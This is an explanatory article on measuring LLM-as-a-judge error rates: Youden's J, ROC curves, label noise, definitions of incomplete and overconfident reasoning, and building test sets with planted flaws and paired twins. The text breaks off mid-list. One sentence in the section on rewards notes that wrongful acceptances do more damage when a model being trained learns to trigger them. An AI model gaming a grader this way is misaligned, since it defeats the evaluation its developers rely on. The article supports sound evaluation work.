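# Calibrating AI Judges: Testing Whether They Can Tell Correct Reasoning from Incomplete and Overconfident Reasoning

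## What a model judge does and how its errors are counted

A model judge is a language model, with its prompt and settings, that grades the responses of other language models. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The judge is given a question, a response and grading instructions, and returns a verdict or a score, often with a written rationale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the judge scores a single response, picks the better of two, or compares a response with a reference answer. The judges discussed below grade one response at a time, then accept or reject it.

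Developers use judges because expert graders are slow and expensive and ordinary programs are bad at grading free text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, gives the example of a string-matching program that can reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. A language model can usually identify the two as equal.

### Where judges are in use

Model judges score benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which researchers compare models. They also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many answers and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sometimes one judge does both. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and used the same model and grading template to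 assign rewards of 1 or 0 during training. This kind of grading is cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for fifty training steps.

Companies also run judges on products already in use. In *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to test AI products, describe how a team samples live traffic and runs the judge on it afterwards, usually without reference answers to check against. Descript, whose AI agent edits video, moved from manual grading to model judges with periodic human checks, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

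In all of these settings, the verdict is used in place of a fact about the response, and it can be wrong. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines treat the verdict as the truth or correct it with rules of thumb. The choice of judge alone can change a score. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical models, used three judges to grade answers to HealthBench, a benchmark whose grading criteria physicians wrote. CompassJudger-2-32B-Instruct gave the highest scores throughout and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest. The MedPsy models ranked in the same order under all three judges, but each judge gave a different figure for how good a model's answers were in absolute terms.

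### The two-by-two table

To count a judge's errors, a tester needs responses that already carry a trusted label, normally from a human expert, marking each one as correct or flawed. Take an invented case. A tester shows a judge 400 labelled responses. A hundred are correct and a hundred contain a wrong step. Another hundred are incomplete: everything in them may be true, but the reasoning lacks a step, case or condition that its conclusion needs. The last hundred are overconfident, with a conclusion firmer than the evidence or argument supports. The judge accepts 92 of the correct responses, 8 of those with a wrong step, 70 of the incomplete ones and 45 of the overconfident ones. Pooling the flawed responses gives this table:

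| | Label: correct | Label: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 92 (true positives) | 123 (false positives) |
| Judge rejects | 8 (false negatives) | 177 (true negatives) |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

"Positive" here means that the judge accepted the response, and "true" means that the verdict matches the label. A false positive is therefore a flawed response that got through. Four quantities follow from the table:

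- Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts: 92/100 = 0.92.
- Specificity is the share of flawed responses that the judge rejects: 177/300 = 0.59.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed responses that the judge accepts, which is one minus specificity: 123/300 = 0.41.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one: 0.92 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.51.

J, which statisticians first used for diagnostic tests, also equals sensitivity minus the false acceptance rate. It measures how much more likely the judge is to accept a correct response than a flawed one. J is 1 when the judge makes no errors and 0 when its verdicts carry no information. If J is below 0, the tester would do better to reverse every verdict.

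Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show what J does to a comparison between models. If a share *x* of a model's responses is correct, the judge in the example accepts a share

$$y = 0.92x + 0.41(1-x) = 0.41 + 0.51x$$

Suppose one model gets 60% of its answers right and another gets 70%. The judge accepts 71.6% of the weaker model's responses and 76.7% of the stronger one's. The ten-point gap has shrunk to 5.1 points, which is ten times J, and both scores are too high. They would be too low for a very good model. By the formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, this judge's acceptance rate overstates accuracy until about 84% of responses are correct, and understates it beyond that point. (Someone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can undo the distortion in the average.)

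Real judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters checked a judge's grades of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge accepted a correct answer in 61.2% of all cases and a wrong one in 0.9%; it rejected a correct answer in 10.8% and a wrong one in 27.1%. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.85, its specificity 0.97 and its J 0.82. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge from work on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Its sensitivity was similar, at 0.84, but its specificity was only 0.66 and its J about 0.50. A rule-based program on the same benchmark rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones.

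J alone doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept flawed responses or reject correct ones. In another study in the survey, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, wrongly accepted only 2.0% of flawed responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J of 0.59 is not far from that of the lenient MATH-500 judge, which errs mainly by accepting flawed responses. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore worth reporting alongside J.

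J also matters when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common training method that samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If the judge accepts a fixed share of flawed answers, the average rises, but subtracting it cancels the effect. The remaining difference between correct and flawed answers is proportional to J. The paper's mathematical model predicts that training improves a model when J is above 0, neither improves nor worsens it at 0, and makes it worse below 0. Experiments on Python programming, with artificial errors in the rewards, showed the same turning point.

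Errors could do different amounts of harm at the same J, though. At J = 0.3, models in those experiments scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The errors in these experiments were random. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that wrongful acceptances do more damage when a model can learn to trigger them, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

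### Why plain agreement misleads

A judge can agree with the labels most of the time without distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. Suppose 90% of the responses are correct and the judge accepts everything. It agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but its sensitivity and false acceptance rate are both 1, so J is 0.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) examines how well models reconcile clashing edits to the same code. One judge in the study agreed with human labels on 17 of 20 cases, or 85%. But people had labelled 16 of the 20 acceptable, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 80%. The study's judge accepted 15 of the 16 acceptable resolutions and two of the four bad ones. Its specificity was therefore 0.5, calculated from only four cases.

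Choosing a judge by agreement can also lead to the wrong choice. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. Judge A misses 20 violations and judge B misses 36, but B raises fewer false alarms. Because most responses are clean, B has higher agreement, 90% to A's 85%, even though A has a higher J, 0.61 to B's 0.49. A judge that accepted all 1,000 responses would have had higher agreement than either, at about 92%.

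Other familiar measures share the problem. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are in fact correct. Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for the amount that chance alone would produce. Both move when the share of correct responses moves, even if the judge stays exactly as it was. Here is the judge from the invented example (sensitivity 0.92, specificity 0.59) on three sets of responses:

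| Share of responses that are correct | Agreement | Precision | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.2% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 88.7% | 95.3% | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 91.7% | 99.6% | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Husain's earlier guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, warns against raw agreement on lopsided data and recommends precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) instead. Collot and colleagues object to precision for the reason shown in the table, and choose judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their objection to kappa matters most when comparing figures from different datasets, and less when raters grade the same material. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) uses kappa to compare judges with physicians on one benchmark, where the best judge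 reached 0.694 and the physicians 0.709.

J is constant in the table only because the mix of wrong steps, gaps and overconfidence among the flawed responses does not change. If every flawed response were incomplete, the false acceptance rate would be 0.70 and J would drop to 0.22.

All of these measures also assume the labels are correct. Two physicians who graded the same 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, agreed on 75.6% of them. When labels are that uncertain, the measured "sensitivity" is how often the judge accepts what the annotator accepted, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. This can differ from how often the judge accepts what is correct.

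### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many judges output a score, and a response counts as accepted if its score is above a chosen threshold. For example, a judge might give three correct responses scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two flawed ones 0.7 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepts two of the three correct responses and one of the two flawed ones, so J is 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17. Raising the threshold to 0.75 excludes the flawed response but keeps both correct ones, so J rises to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.35, the judge accepts all three correct responses and one flawed one, so J is 0.50.

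The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false acceptance rate for every possible threshold. With the false acceptance rate first, the three thresholds above give the points (0.50, 0.67), (0, 0.67) and (0.50, 1). A judge that guessed at random would fall on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and J is the height of a point above that diagonal.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the judge's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random flawed one. The five responses make six such pairs, and the correct response scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A judge that scored at random would average 0.5. A tester can compute J for a judge that answers only "accept" or "reject", but computing AUC requires scores.

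The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. In the merge-conflict study, the researchers validated their main judge on 292 cases at a threshold of 0.5. It accepted none of the bad resolutions and only 64.6% of the acceptable ones. They were satisfied with this because accepting bad resolutions would inflate every success rate they reported, whereas a strict judge gives a lower bound on those rates.

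### Papers that count the other way round

Many authors treat a judge as a detector of errors, so a "positive" is a response the judge flags. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar give the example of a judge that catches 8 of 10 failures and passes 95 of 100 good outputs, for a true positive rate (sensitivity) of 80% and a true negative rate (specificity) of 95%. If acceptance were the positive verdict, the same judge would have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. Collot and colleagues also count policy violations as positives, and *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) defines a true positive as an error the judge caught.

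J is 0.75 for Husain and Shankar's judge under either convention, because swapping the labels only swaps sensitivity and specificity. The meaning of "false positive" does change. It is a good response that the judge flagged if flagging an error counts as positive, and a bad response that the judge accepted if acceptance does. From here on, acceptance is the positive verdict, including in figures from papers that use the opposite convention.

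### Three things called calibration

In statistics, calibration usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a judge gives each of 50 responses an 80% chance of being correct, about 40 should be correct.

"Calibrating" can also mean choosing a threshold. Collot and colleagues use "calibrating the decision threshold" to mean finding the threshold with the highest J on labelled data separate from the data used to test the judge.

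Lee and colleagues use "calibration dataset" in another sense, to mean a set of responses with human labels. They use these labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then correct an aggregate score for the judge's errors. From here on, "calibration" means setting a threshold or correcting an aggregate score.

None of the three increases separation, the degree to which a judge's scores for correct responses differ from its scores for flawed ones. Matching probabilities to frequencies typically rescales the scores without changing the order of the responses, so the AUC doesn't improve. A judge can even be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still be useless. If 90% of responses are correct and it states "90%" for every one, its probabilities match the frequencies, but its AUC is 0.5. Moving the threshold picks a different point on the same ROC curve, so it can raise J only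 to the maximum J on that curve. Correcting an aggregate changes the reported average but not the individual verdicts, so the 70 incomplete responses that the judge accepted in the invented example would remain accepted.

Practitioners also use "calibration" more loosely. Anthropic advises teams to calibrate judges closely against human experts, which in practice often involves rewriting the grading instructions until the judge's verdicts match the experts'. Rewriting can improve how well the judge separates correct from flawed reasoning, because a new prompt can change its verdicts. Its sensitivity and specificity may also change, so the tester has to measure them again.

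## Defining correct, incomplete and overconfident reasoning

A judge's measured error rates are only as reliable as the labels, so a usable definition has to settle in advance how to label borderline responses. Most of these responses are borderline because they leave something out.

### Three attributes, labelled separately

A grader can check whether a response's steps are valid, whether it leaves out anything the question requires, and whether it claims more certainty than it has earned. Correct reasoning passes all three checks. Here is a correct proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n:

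> n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even. If n leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, then n is a multiple of 3. If it leaves remainder 1, then n − 1 is. If it leaves remainder 2, then n + 1 is. So the product is divisible by both 2 and 3, and therefore by 6.

Small changes to the proof make it fail one check at a time:

| Version | Change to the proof | Steps valid? | Complete? | Confidence fits? |
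|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong step | Argues that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missing case | Leaves out remainder 2, and claims the result only for remainders 0 and 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overclaimed | Adds: "n⁵ − n is 30, 240 and 1,020 for n = 2, 3 and 4, so it is certainly always divisible by 30" | Yes | Yes | No |

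The wrong step is false for 1, 2 and 3, although the conclusion is still true. The added claim about n⁵ − n is also true, but three examples don't prove it. That version would pass if it said "may be" instead of "is certainly".

To keep the attributes in the table separate, the grader judges confidence as if every step before the conclusion were true. The wrong-step version therefore fails only on validity. Without this convention, any proof with a false step could also count as overconfident, since an invalid argument doesn't support its conclusion.

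One response can fail several checks. If the missing-case version ended with "for every n", it would be both incomplete and overconfident, because its steps cover only two of the three remainders. Graders should therefore record all three attributes instead of picking one category. Responses from real models often fail on more than one attribute, but each flawed response in the invented test of 400 fails on only one, to keep the arithmetic simple.

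### Which gaps count

No written proof includes every step. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, count a proof as complete if each step follows from the problem statement, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. What counts as standard depends on the reader, and a student may be unable to follow a proof that satisfies a specialist. Shortening a proof can also make it incomplete. When Petrov and colleagues pushed models hard to write shorter proofs, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points, because models skipped difficult steps or asserted them without justification.

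In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a judge prompt that separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error, such as a miscalculation or a fallacy, breaks the chain of reasoning, and the judge doesn't check the steps that depend on it. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is insufficient, and the judge assumes the conclusion and checks the rest. This distinction is a good way to tell a wrong step from an incomplete one, but it doesn't establish how big a gap has to be to make a proof unacceptable. Under this prompt any gap is enough, since the judge accepts only proofs that justify every step rigorously.

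*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a gap in a proof is large enough to count. A gap counts if the rest of the proof depends on the missing step and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. Omitted routine algebra fails the second condition, so it doesn't count. An unproved inequality at the centre of the argument usually meets both.

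The missing remainder is hard to classify under this test. The proof needs it, but any competent reader could supply it in one line, so by the two conditions it shouldn't count as a critical gap. Yet the same instructions list an omitted case among their examples of critical gaps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 5,062 model-written proofs. Under its judging prompt, a proof loses about one point out of seven for omitting an edge case that is easy to prove, and it passes with five. The missing-case version might well pass there if the grader treats the missing remainder as an edge case, even though it covers a third of all whole numbers.

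Two experts will agree on how to label such a proof only if the definition mentions it. In the invented test, a response is "incomplete" if its conclusion depends on a missing step that a competent reader could not fill in by standard methods. A response is also incomplete if it omits a case, direction or condition that the question asks for, even if it would be easy to add.

A scale can record smaller gaps without failing the proof. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts scored university-level mathematics proofs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A fundamental logical failure gets 0.25 and an oversight in the exposition gets 0.9, which is also the pass mark. A tester can move the pass mark later without relabelling anything. Pass marks differ between studies. Mahdavi and colleagues required six points out of seven on one of their datasets, so a proof with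 five points would fail there but pass under the Open Proof Corpus prompt. A tester can't tell from a score of 0.5 alone whether a step was false or missing, so a scale can't replace the separate attributes.

In medicine, the potential for harm is often a better test of whether an omission matters than logical structure. Every medical answer leaves something out. An answer that recommends ibuprofen for a sprained ankle can omit how the drug works, but it must include the warning for people with stomach ulcers. The grader asks what could happen to a patient who acted on the answer as written. For two graders to agree, the definition has to specify which patient they should imagine (a typical one, or anyone who might plausibly ask) and how serious and how likely the harm must be. Some graders also record severity, as in a benchmark of clinical notes discussed in the next section. The harm test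 and the load-bearing test can give opposite results, because a missing warning may leave the argument for the drug intact, while a gap in that argument may harm nobody if the advice is sound.

### When the judge and the labellers use different standards

A judge can look wrong simply because it applies a different standard from the labellers. For example, ProcessBench and LeanPRM treat missing justifications differently. The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. LeanPRM is a collection of proofs whose step labels come mainly from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a missing justification counts as an error in ProcessBench only if it affects the validity of the solution. In LeanPRM, the first unjustified step and every step after it are labelled incorrect.

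Suppose the second step of a five-step proof makes a true claim without supporting it. The LeanPRM convention counts steps 2 to 5 as wrong, while the proof may contain no error under the ProcessBench convention.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one small judge on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K, an older dataset with human step labels. The LeanPRM judge did better on four of five benchmarks but scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench. They think the labelling convention explains most of that gap, but they haven't tested this. Over a longer training run, the judge flagged steps before ProcessBench's first marked error more often, up from 158 times to 379, which would be expected if it were learning a stricter standard. But the training data also changed during that run, and ProcessBench's solutions resemble those in PRM800K, which would favour the PRM800K judge whatever the labelling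 convention.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems, also sets a strict standard. It counts a step as incorrect if the step lacks sufficient support or builds on an earlier mistake. Nie and colleagues used this benchmark and FirstProof-Eval, a set of solutions to research-level problems, and had to write a different policy for each. On Hard2Verify, omitting a necessary, non-routine argument is grounds for rejection. FirstProof-Eval allows proof sketches, so the same omission is minor as long as the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, with no sign that the route fails.

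Changing the instructions alone can greatly change a judge's error rates. Mahdavi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on 204 competition proofs with several prompts. Under the Open Proof Corpus prompt, it accepted 99% of the correct proofs, but only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Under the strict prompt with critical errors and justification gaps, it accepted 45% of the correct proofs, and 94% of those it accepted were correct. A tester who saw only the second result might conclude that the model can't recognise a correct proof, but much of the difference comes from how strict it was told to be.

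The simplest precaution is to give the judge the labellers' definitions word for word. It also helps if the judge lists the gaps it finds and rates how serious each one is before giving a verdict. In the system of Nie and colleagues, a model labels each suspected error as not real, minor or substantial. A judge that calls a missing step minor is probably applying a different standard from the labellers, while one that never mentions the step more likely missed it.

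Completeness also needs a label for the whole response, because a missing part is not located in any step. One LeanPRM proof sets out to show that a sum of quadratics is zero at two different points, but stops after 19 steps without producing either point. By convention the last step is labeled incorrect, although it only introduces a symbol. Four commercial models accepted all 19 steps, which is defensible for each step on its own but plainly wrong as an assessment of the whole proof.

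### Defining overconfidence

The proof-grading rules above mostly cover validity and completeness, so confidence needs a separate definition. Nie and colleagues tell the judge to ignore errors in optional remarks, so a judge that followed their rules would accept the overclaimed version of the proof.

To decide whether a conclusion is stronger than its support, the grader first writes it down with the certainty the response gives it, then writes down the strongest conclusion that the steps and evidence would justify if they were all true. A short scale, such as "possible", "likely", "almost certain" and "proved", makes the two easier to compare. If the response's conclusion is higher on the scale than the justified one, the grader labels the reasoning "overconfident". For example, a response might cite one small trial in which a drug lowered blood pressure and conclude that the drug "will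 lower your blood pressure". This is overconfident because the response claims near certainty, while the trial supports "likely" at best.

Graders will apply this differently unless the definition also covers a few common situations:

- A flat statement without any hedge counts as "almost certain", and "therefore" at the end of a proof counts as "proved".
- Common knowledge counts as support. Nobody has to argue that Paris is in France.
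- A general disclaimer at the end ("please consult an expert") doesn't soften a specific claim made earlier.
- Too much caution is not overconfidence. A complete proof that ends with "I think this is right" passes.

Being overconfident is different from being wrong. Someone who says that five coin tosses probably won't all come up heads has judged the odds correctly, since the chance is 1 in 32. If all five do come up heads, the prediction was wrong but not overconfident. The claim about n⁵ − n is true but overconfident. Graders should ideally label confidence before they see the answer key, because it is tempting to forgive an overclaim that turns out to be true.

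In practice the two flaws usually occur together. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found an admission of failure in only 114, all but five of them from OpenAI's o3. If a tester used only wrong answers as examples of overconfidence, a judge could do well on them by spotting the errors and ignoring how certain the responses sounded. The overconfidence label is informative only if some of the responses that carry it reach true conclusions.

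### When experts disagree

Careful definitions reduce disagreement between graders but don't remove it. The 13 graders of the Open Proof Corpus had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a written reason. In a pilot, four of them graded about 300 proofs, with roughly a third going to two graders. The team then revised the instructions. Graders could abstain if a proof was outside their expertise or too convoluted. They could also mark a judgement as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. Across the corpus, about 10% of proofs went to two graders, and a coordinator reviewed the disagreements. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have helped.

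Gonzalez and colleagues assigned each problem to two experts where possible and had a third settle disagreements. Pandit and colleagues annotated three responses themselves, refined the instructions with the annotators, and then put every annotation through three rounds of review. Adjudication and review give better labels, but the final label no longer shows that anyone disagreed, so the original votes are worth keeping. Leaving out responses marked "uncertain" removes the hardest cases and can make the judge look more accurate than it is, so a tester should report results with and without them.

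Measured disagreement gives a rough limit on how well a judge can score. Two graders of the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had marked. If each errs independently at a rate *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives *p* of about 5%, so even a perfect judge would match only about 95% of one grader's labels. A judge that matched more would probably be reproducing the graders' mistakes.

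The 90.4% figure is how often two fallible graders agree, and each of them is right more often than that. Mahdavi and colleagues treat it as the accuracy of a human grader and, because GPT-OSS-120B reached 87.7%, conclude that the corpus is too noisy to test strong judges. Their concern is still partly justified, because by the same arithmetic the model's own error rate is about 8%, and more than a third of its apparent errors are errors in the labels.

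The assumption of independence is optimistic, because both graders can miss the same subtle error. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they found that 5 of the 42 solutions labelled valid were flawed, despite the three rounds of review. One proof, about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, assumed that every cut runs all the way across. A counterexample is one rectangle on top of two side by side. Another solution left out half of the argument. A judge that graded all 200 solutions correctly would have had a measured sensitivity of 37/42, or 0.88, on the original labels.

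Labels from software have errors too. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, it rated 13 of them as sound.

Label errors distort the results most for the smaller class. Suppose 100 of 400 responses are truly correct and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. The set labelled "correct" then contains 95 correct responses and 15 flawed ones. A perfect judge would have a measured sensitivity of 95/110, or 0.86, a specificity of 0.98 and a J of about 0.85. Errors on this scale can't explain why the judge in the invented test accepts 70 of 100 incomplete responses, but a more lenient standard for gaps could.

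## Building the labelled test set

The responses in a test set should resemble those the judge will grade in use, so the tester starts by collecting real ones from the models it will judge. If the logs contain too few questions of some kind, a language model can write more. Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* advises generating only the questions this way and running them through the real system to get the responses. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) suggests first writing roughly 20 combinations of features by hand, such as a vegan user, Italian food and a multi-step request, because models tend to repeat themselves when asked only for "test queries".

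Experts then label each response using the definitions in the previous section and record their reason for each label. Without the reason, the tester can't tell whether the judge rejected a flawed response because of its flaw. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on reviewing computer-chip designs written as code. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Husain and Shankar recommend at least 100 labelled examples for a judge and say a person should check every label.

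### Finding more real flaws

Some failure modes are rare. If 5% of responses are overconfident, an expert has to read about 2,000 responses to find 100 overconfident ones. Enrichment reduces this work by sampling more heavily where flaws are common.

The judge's own rejections look like a convenient place to search, and Husain and Shankar do suggest labelling flagged responses first. That is a good way to discover new kinds of failure, but it distorts the error rates. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 correct and 1,000 overconfident responses, and the judge from the invented example accepts 920 of the correct ones and 450 of the overconfident ones. An expert labels everything the judge rejected but only a tenth of what it accepted:

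| | Accepted and labelled | Rejected and labelled | Measured acceptance rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92 | 80 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Overconfident | 45 | 550 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The judge now seems to catch nearly all overconfidence and to reject almost half of the correct responses. Neither is true.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually offer a prostate biopsy only to men with a high result on a blood test, so they learn little about cancer among the others. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, a test studied this way seems to miss fewer ill patients and raise more false alarms than it really does. A tester who knows the sampling rates can correct for the bias, here by counting each labelled accepted response ten times. But *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation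 study, found that such corrections fail when the data contain few missed cases, which in a test of a judge are the flawed responses it accepted.

Choosing responses without looking at the judge's verdicts is safer. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) asked physicians to check a judge's verdicts on overconfident medical answers. The first two review sets, built around the judge's own labels, contained too few unsafe answers to show how often the judge caught them. Afrasyab therefore chose another 72 answers using only the type of question and the prompt. The questions lacked clinical details or test results, or were uncertain in some other way, and some of the prompts told the model to commit to a definite answer. Such prompts are a good source of overconfident answers. In another part of the study, the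 judge labelled 80% of the answers to one such prompt overconfident, compared with 47% for an ordinary prompt.

Enrichment still changes which flaws are in the set. An overconfident answer to a question with missing test results may be easier or harder to recognise than a typical one. Testers should therefore record how they found each response, and keep a random sample of ordinary traffic to estimate how often each failure mode occurs. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions governed by written rules, uses natural proportions to measure how often problems occur and balanced subsets to compare judges.

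### Planting flaws in correct responses

If real flaws are still too scarce, the tester can edit a flaw into a correct response and will then know exactly what is wrong and where. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, had almost no responses that reached a correct final answer despite a conceptual error, so it took 120 clean responses, misstated a rule or formula in 60 and changed one digit in the other 60.

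An expert still needs to label the edited response. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They designed each error to lower the score by a certain number of points under a marking scheme. When two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions, they gave the same score out of seven to only 58% of them, though their scores were within one point of each other for 85%.

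Planted flaws also tend to be easier to detect. Mahmud tested 12 reviewers on 42 chip designs that each had both a real bug, written by a language model, and a planted one. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in only 9 of 504. Mahmud tentatively suggests that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own bug is embedded in code that looks right.

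*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap for answers drawn from databases. A score based partly on a model judge blocked 70–90% of the planted errors the judge was meant to catch, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the text-to-SQL model produced itself. The 70–90% figure is inflated because the score also blocked at least a third of the answers before anyone planted errors in them.

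Edits can also make the surrounding text awkward. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers and found that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences. A judge might react to the awkward transition rather than the contradiction. One precaution is to make a harmless edit of similar size in the correct responses.

Researchers can also set up conditions that lead a model to make the mistake itself. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers test for fabricated content, calls such data "semi-natural". Its example is PsiloQA, whose makers withheld the text that a model needed to answer the questions. The errors are the model's own, but the data contain too many of the kind that missing text causes. Afrasyab's prompts for definite answers have the same strength and weakness.

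For these reasons, it is best to use planted flaws only where the test set has too few natural ones, and to report results on the two separately. If a judge catches most planted gaps in reasoning but few natural ones, its score on the natural ones is the better guide to how it will perform in use.

### Paired twins

Planting one flaw in a correct response produces a twin of that response, with the same topic, the same style and most of the same wording. If the judge consistently accepts one twin and rejects the other, the flaw is almost certainly the reason. The tester shows the twins to the judge separately, because the judge won't have a correct version for comparison in actual use. The four versions of the proof about n³ − n in the previous section are twins.

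Twins also help identify a judge that rejects designs too readily. In Mahmud's main test of 114 pairs, GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones and got both twins right in only 40.4% of pairs. EngTrace accounts for this by counting a planted defect as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and doesn't flag the original.

Planting exactly one flaw takes some care. An editor who deletes a case from a proof must also narrow the conclusion, or the response becomes overconfident as well as incomplete. Overconfidence is simpler to plant, since changing "may lower blood pressure" to "will lower blood pressure" leaves the argument intact. Omissions are the hardest, because the deleted fact may still appear elsewhere in the response.

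### Building 500 pairs of clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues ran into this problem when they built 500 pairs of clinical notes, with one planted error per pair, for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The notes summarise consultations between doctors and patients, and AI products now write such notes in many clinics. Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, a company that sells evaluation software, and the team recommends a detection method it designed. This conflict of interest matters more for the paper's comparison of methods than for the test set, which the team has released.

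Public collections pair consultation transcripts with clinicians' notes, which researchers often use as the answer key. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes from two collections with their transcripts. The model found at least one material error or omission in every note, with an average of 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. The 100% figure reflects one model's strict standard, and the notes in one collection were terse by design. Even so, a tester who used these notes as the answer key would penalise judges for finding real omissions.

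The team therefore built its answer key from the transcripts. A model that had not seen the notes listed the facts a complete note must contain, with a supporting quotation for each. More model calls then checked this "fact sheet" for unsupported, trivial and missing items. The team allowed one revision and normally discarded any sheet that still failed. At first, 19 of 57 sheets from one set of real recordings failed, partly because the model had turned garbled speech into definite facts. After the team corrected the procedure, only 4 failed.

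The team tested the extraction on consultations and fact sheets it had written itself. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the team's sheets, but it listed 42 required facts per consultation, compared with the team's 24. The team then kept only the facts whose absence would make a note deficient.

Next, a model used the fact sheets to repair the clinicians' notes, and the repaired notes became the correct twins. Seventeen of the 98 still failed the strictest check, but the team kept them and recorded the failures.

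To plant an omission, the team first had to find every place where a note stated the fact. About a third of the facts (574 of 1,791) appeared more than once. For a complete omission, the editing procedure deleted every statement of the fact. For a partial one, it deleted the main statement and left another in place. A panel of two models from different companies then checked four things:

- whether the fact was really gone (or, for a partial omission, whether only its main statement was)
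- whether all the deleted text concerned that fact
- whether the other facts were still there
- whether the note still read naturally

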